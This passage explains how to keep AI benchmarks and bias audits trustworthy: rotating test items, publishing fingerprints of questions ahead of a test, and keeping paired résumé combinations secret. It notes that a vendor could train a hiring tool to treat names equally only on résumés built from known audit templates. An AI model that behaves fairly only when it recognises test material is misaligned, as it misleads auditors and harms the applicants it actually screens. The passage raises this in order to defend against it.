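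Wohnig and colleagues propose that organisers replace some of the items after every round. The organisers could publish the old items but would never use them again for new scores. Before the test, they would publish a digital fingerprint of the items and answers. Anyone could later compute the fingerprint of the released items and confirm that nobody had changed them after seeing the results. A match would not prove that the questions were good, but researchers could then examine them.

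Renewing a benchmark should take much less work for paired résumés than for medical cases. An auditor could publish the templates, the lists of names and the program that combines them, but keep the combinations secret until after the test. Readers could check the design in advance and recompute the results afterwards, and each test would still use new résumés. A vendor could still train its tool to recognise the templates and treat names equally only on résumés built from them. The auditor would need some résumés written differently, and the employer's own selection rates for comparison, to detect this.
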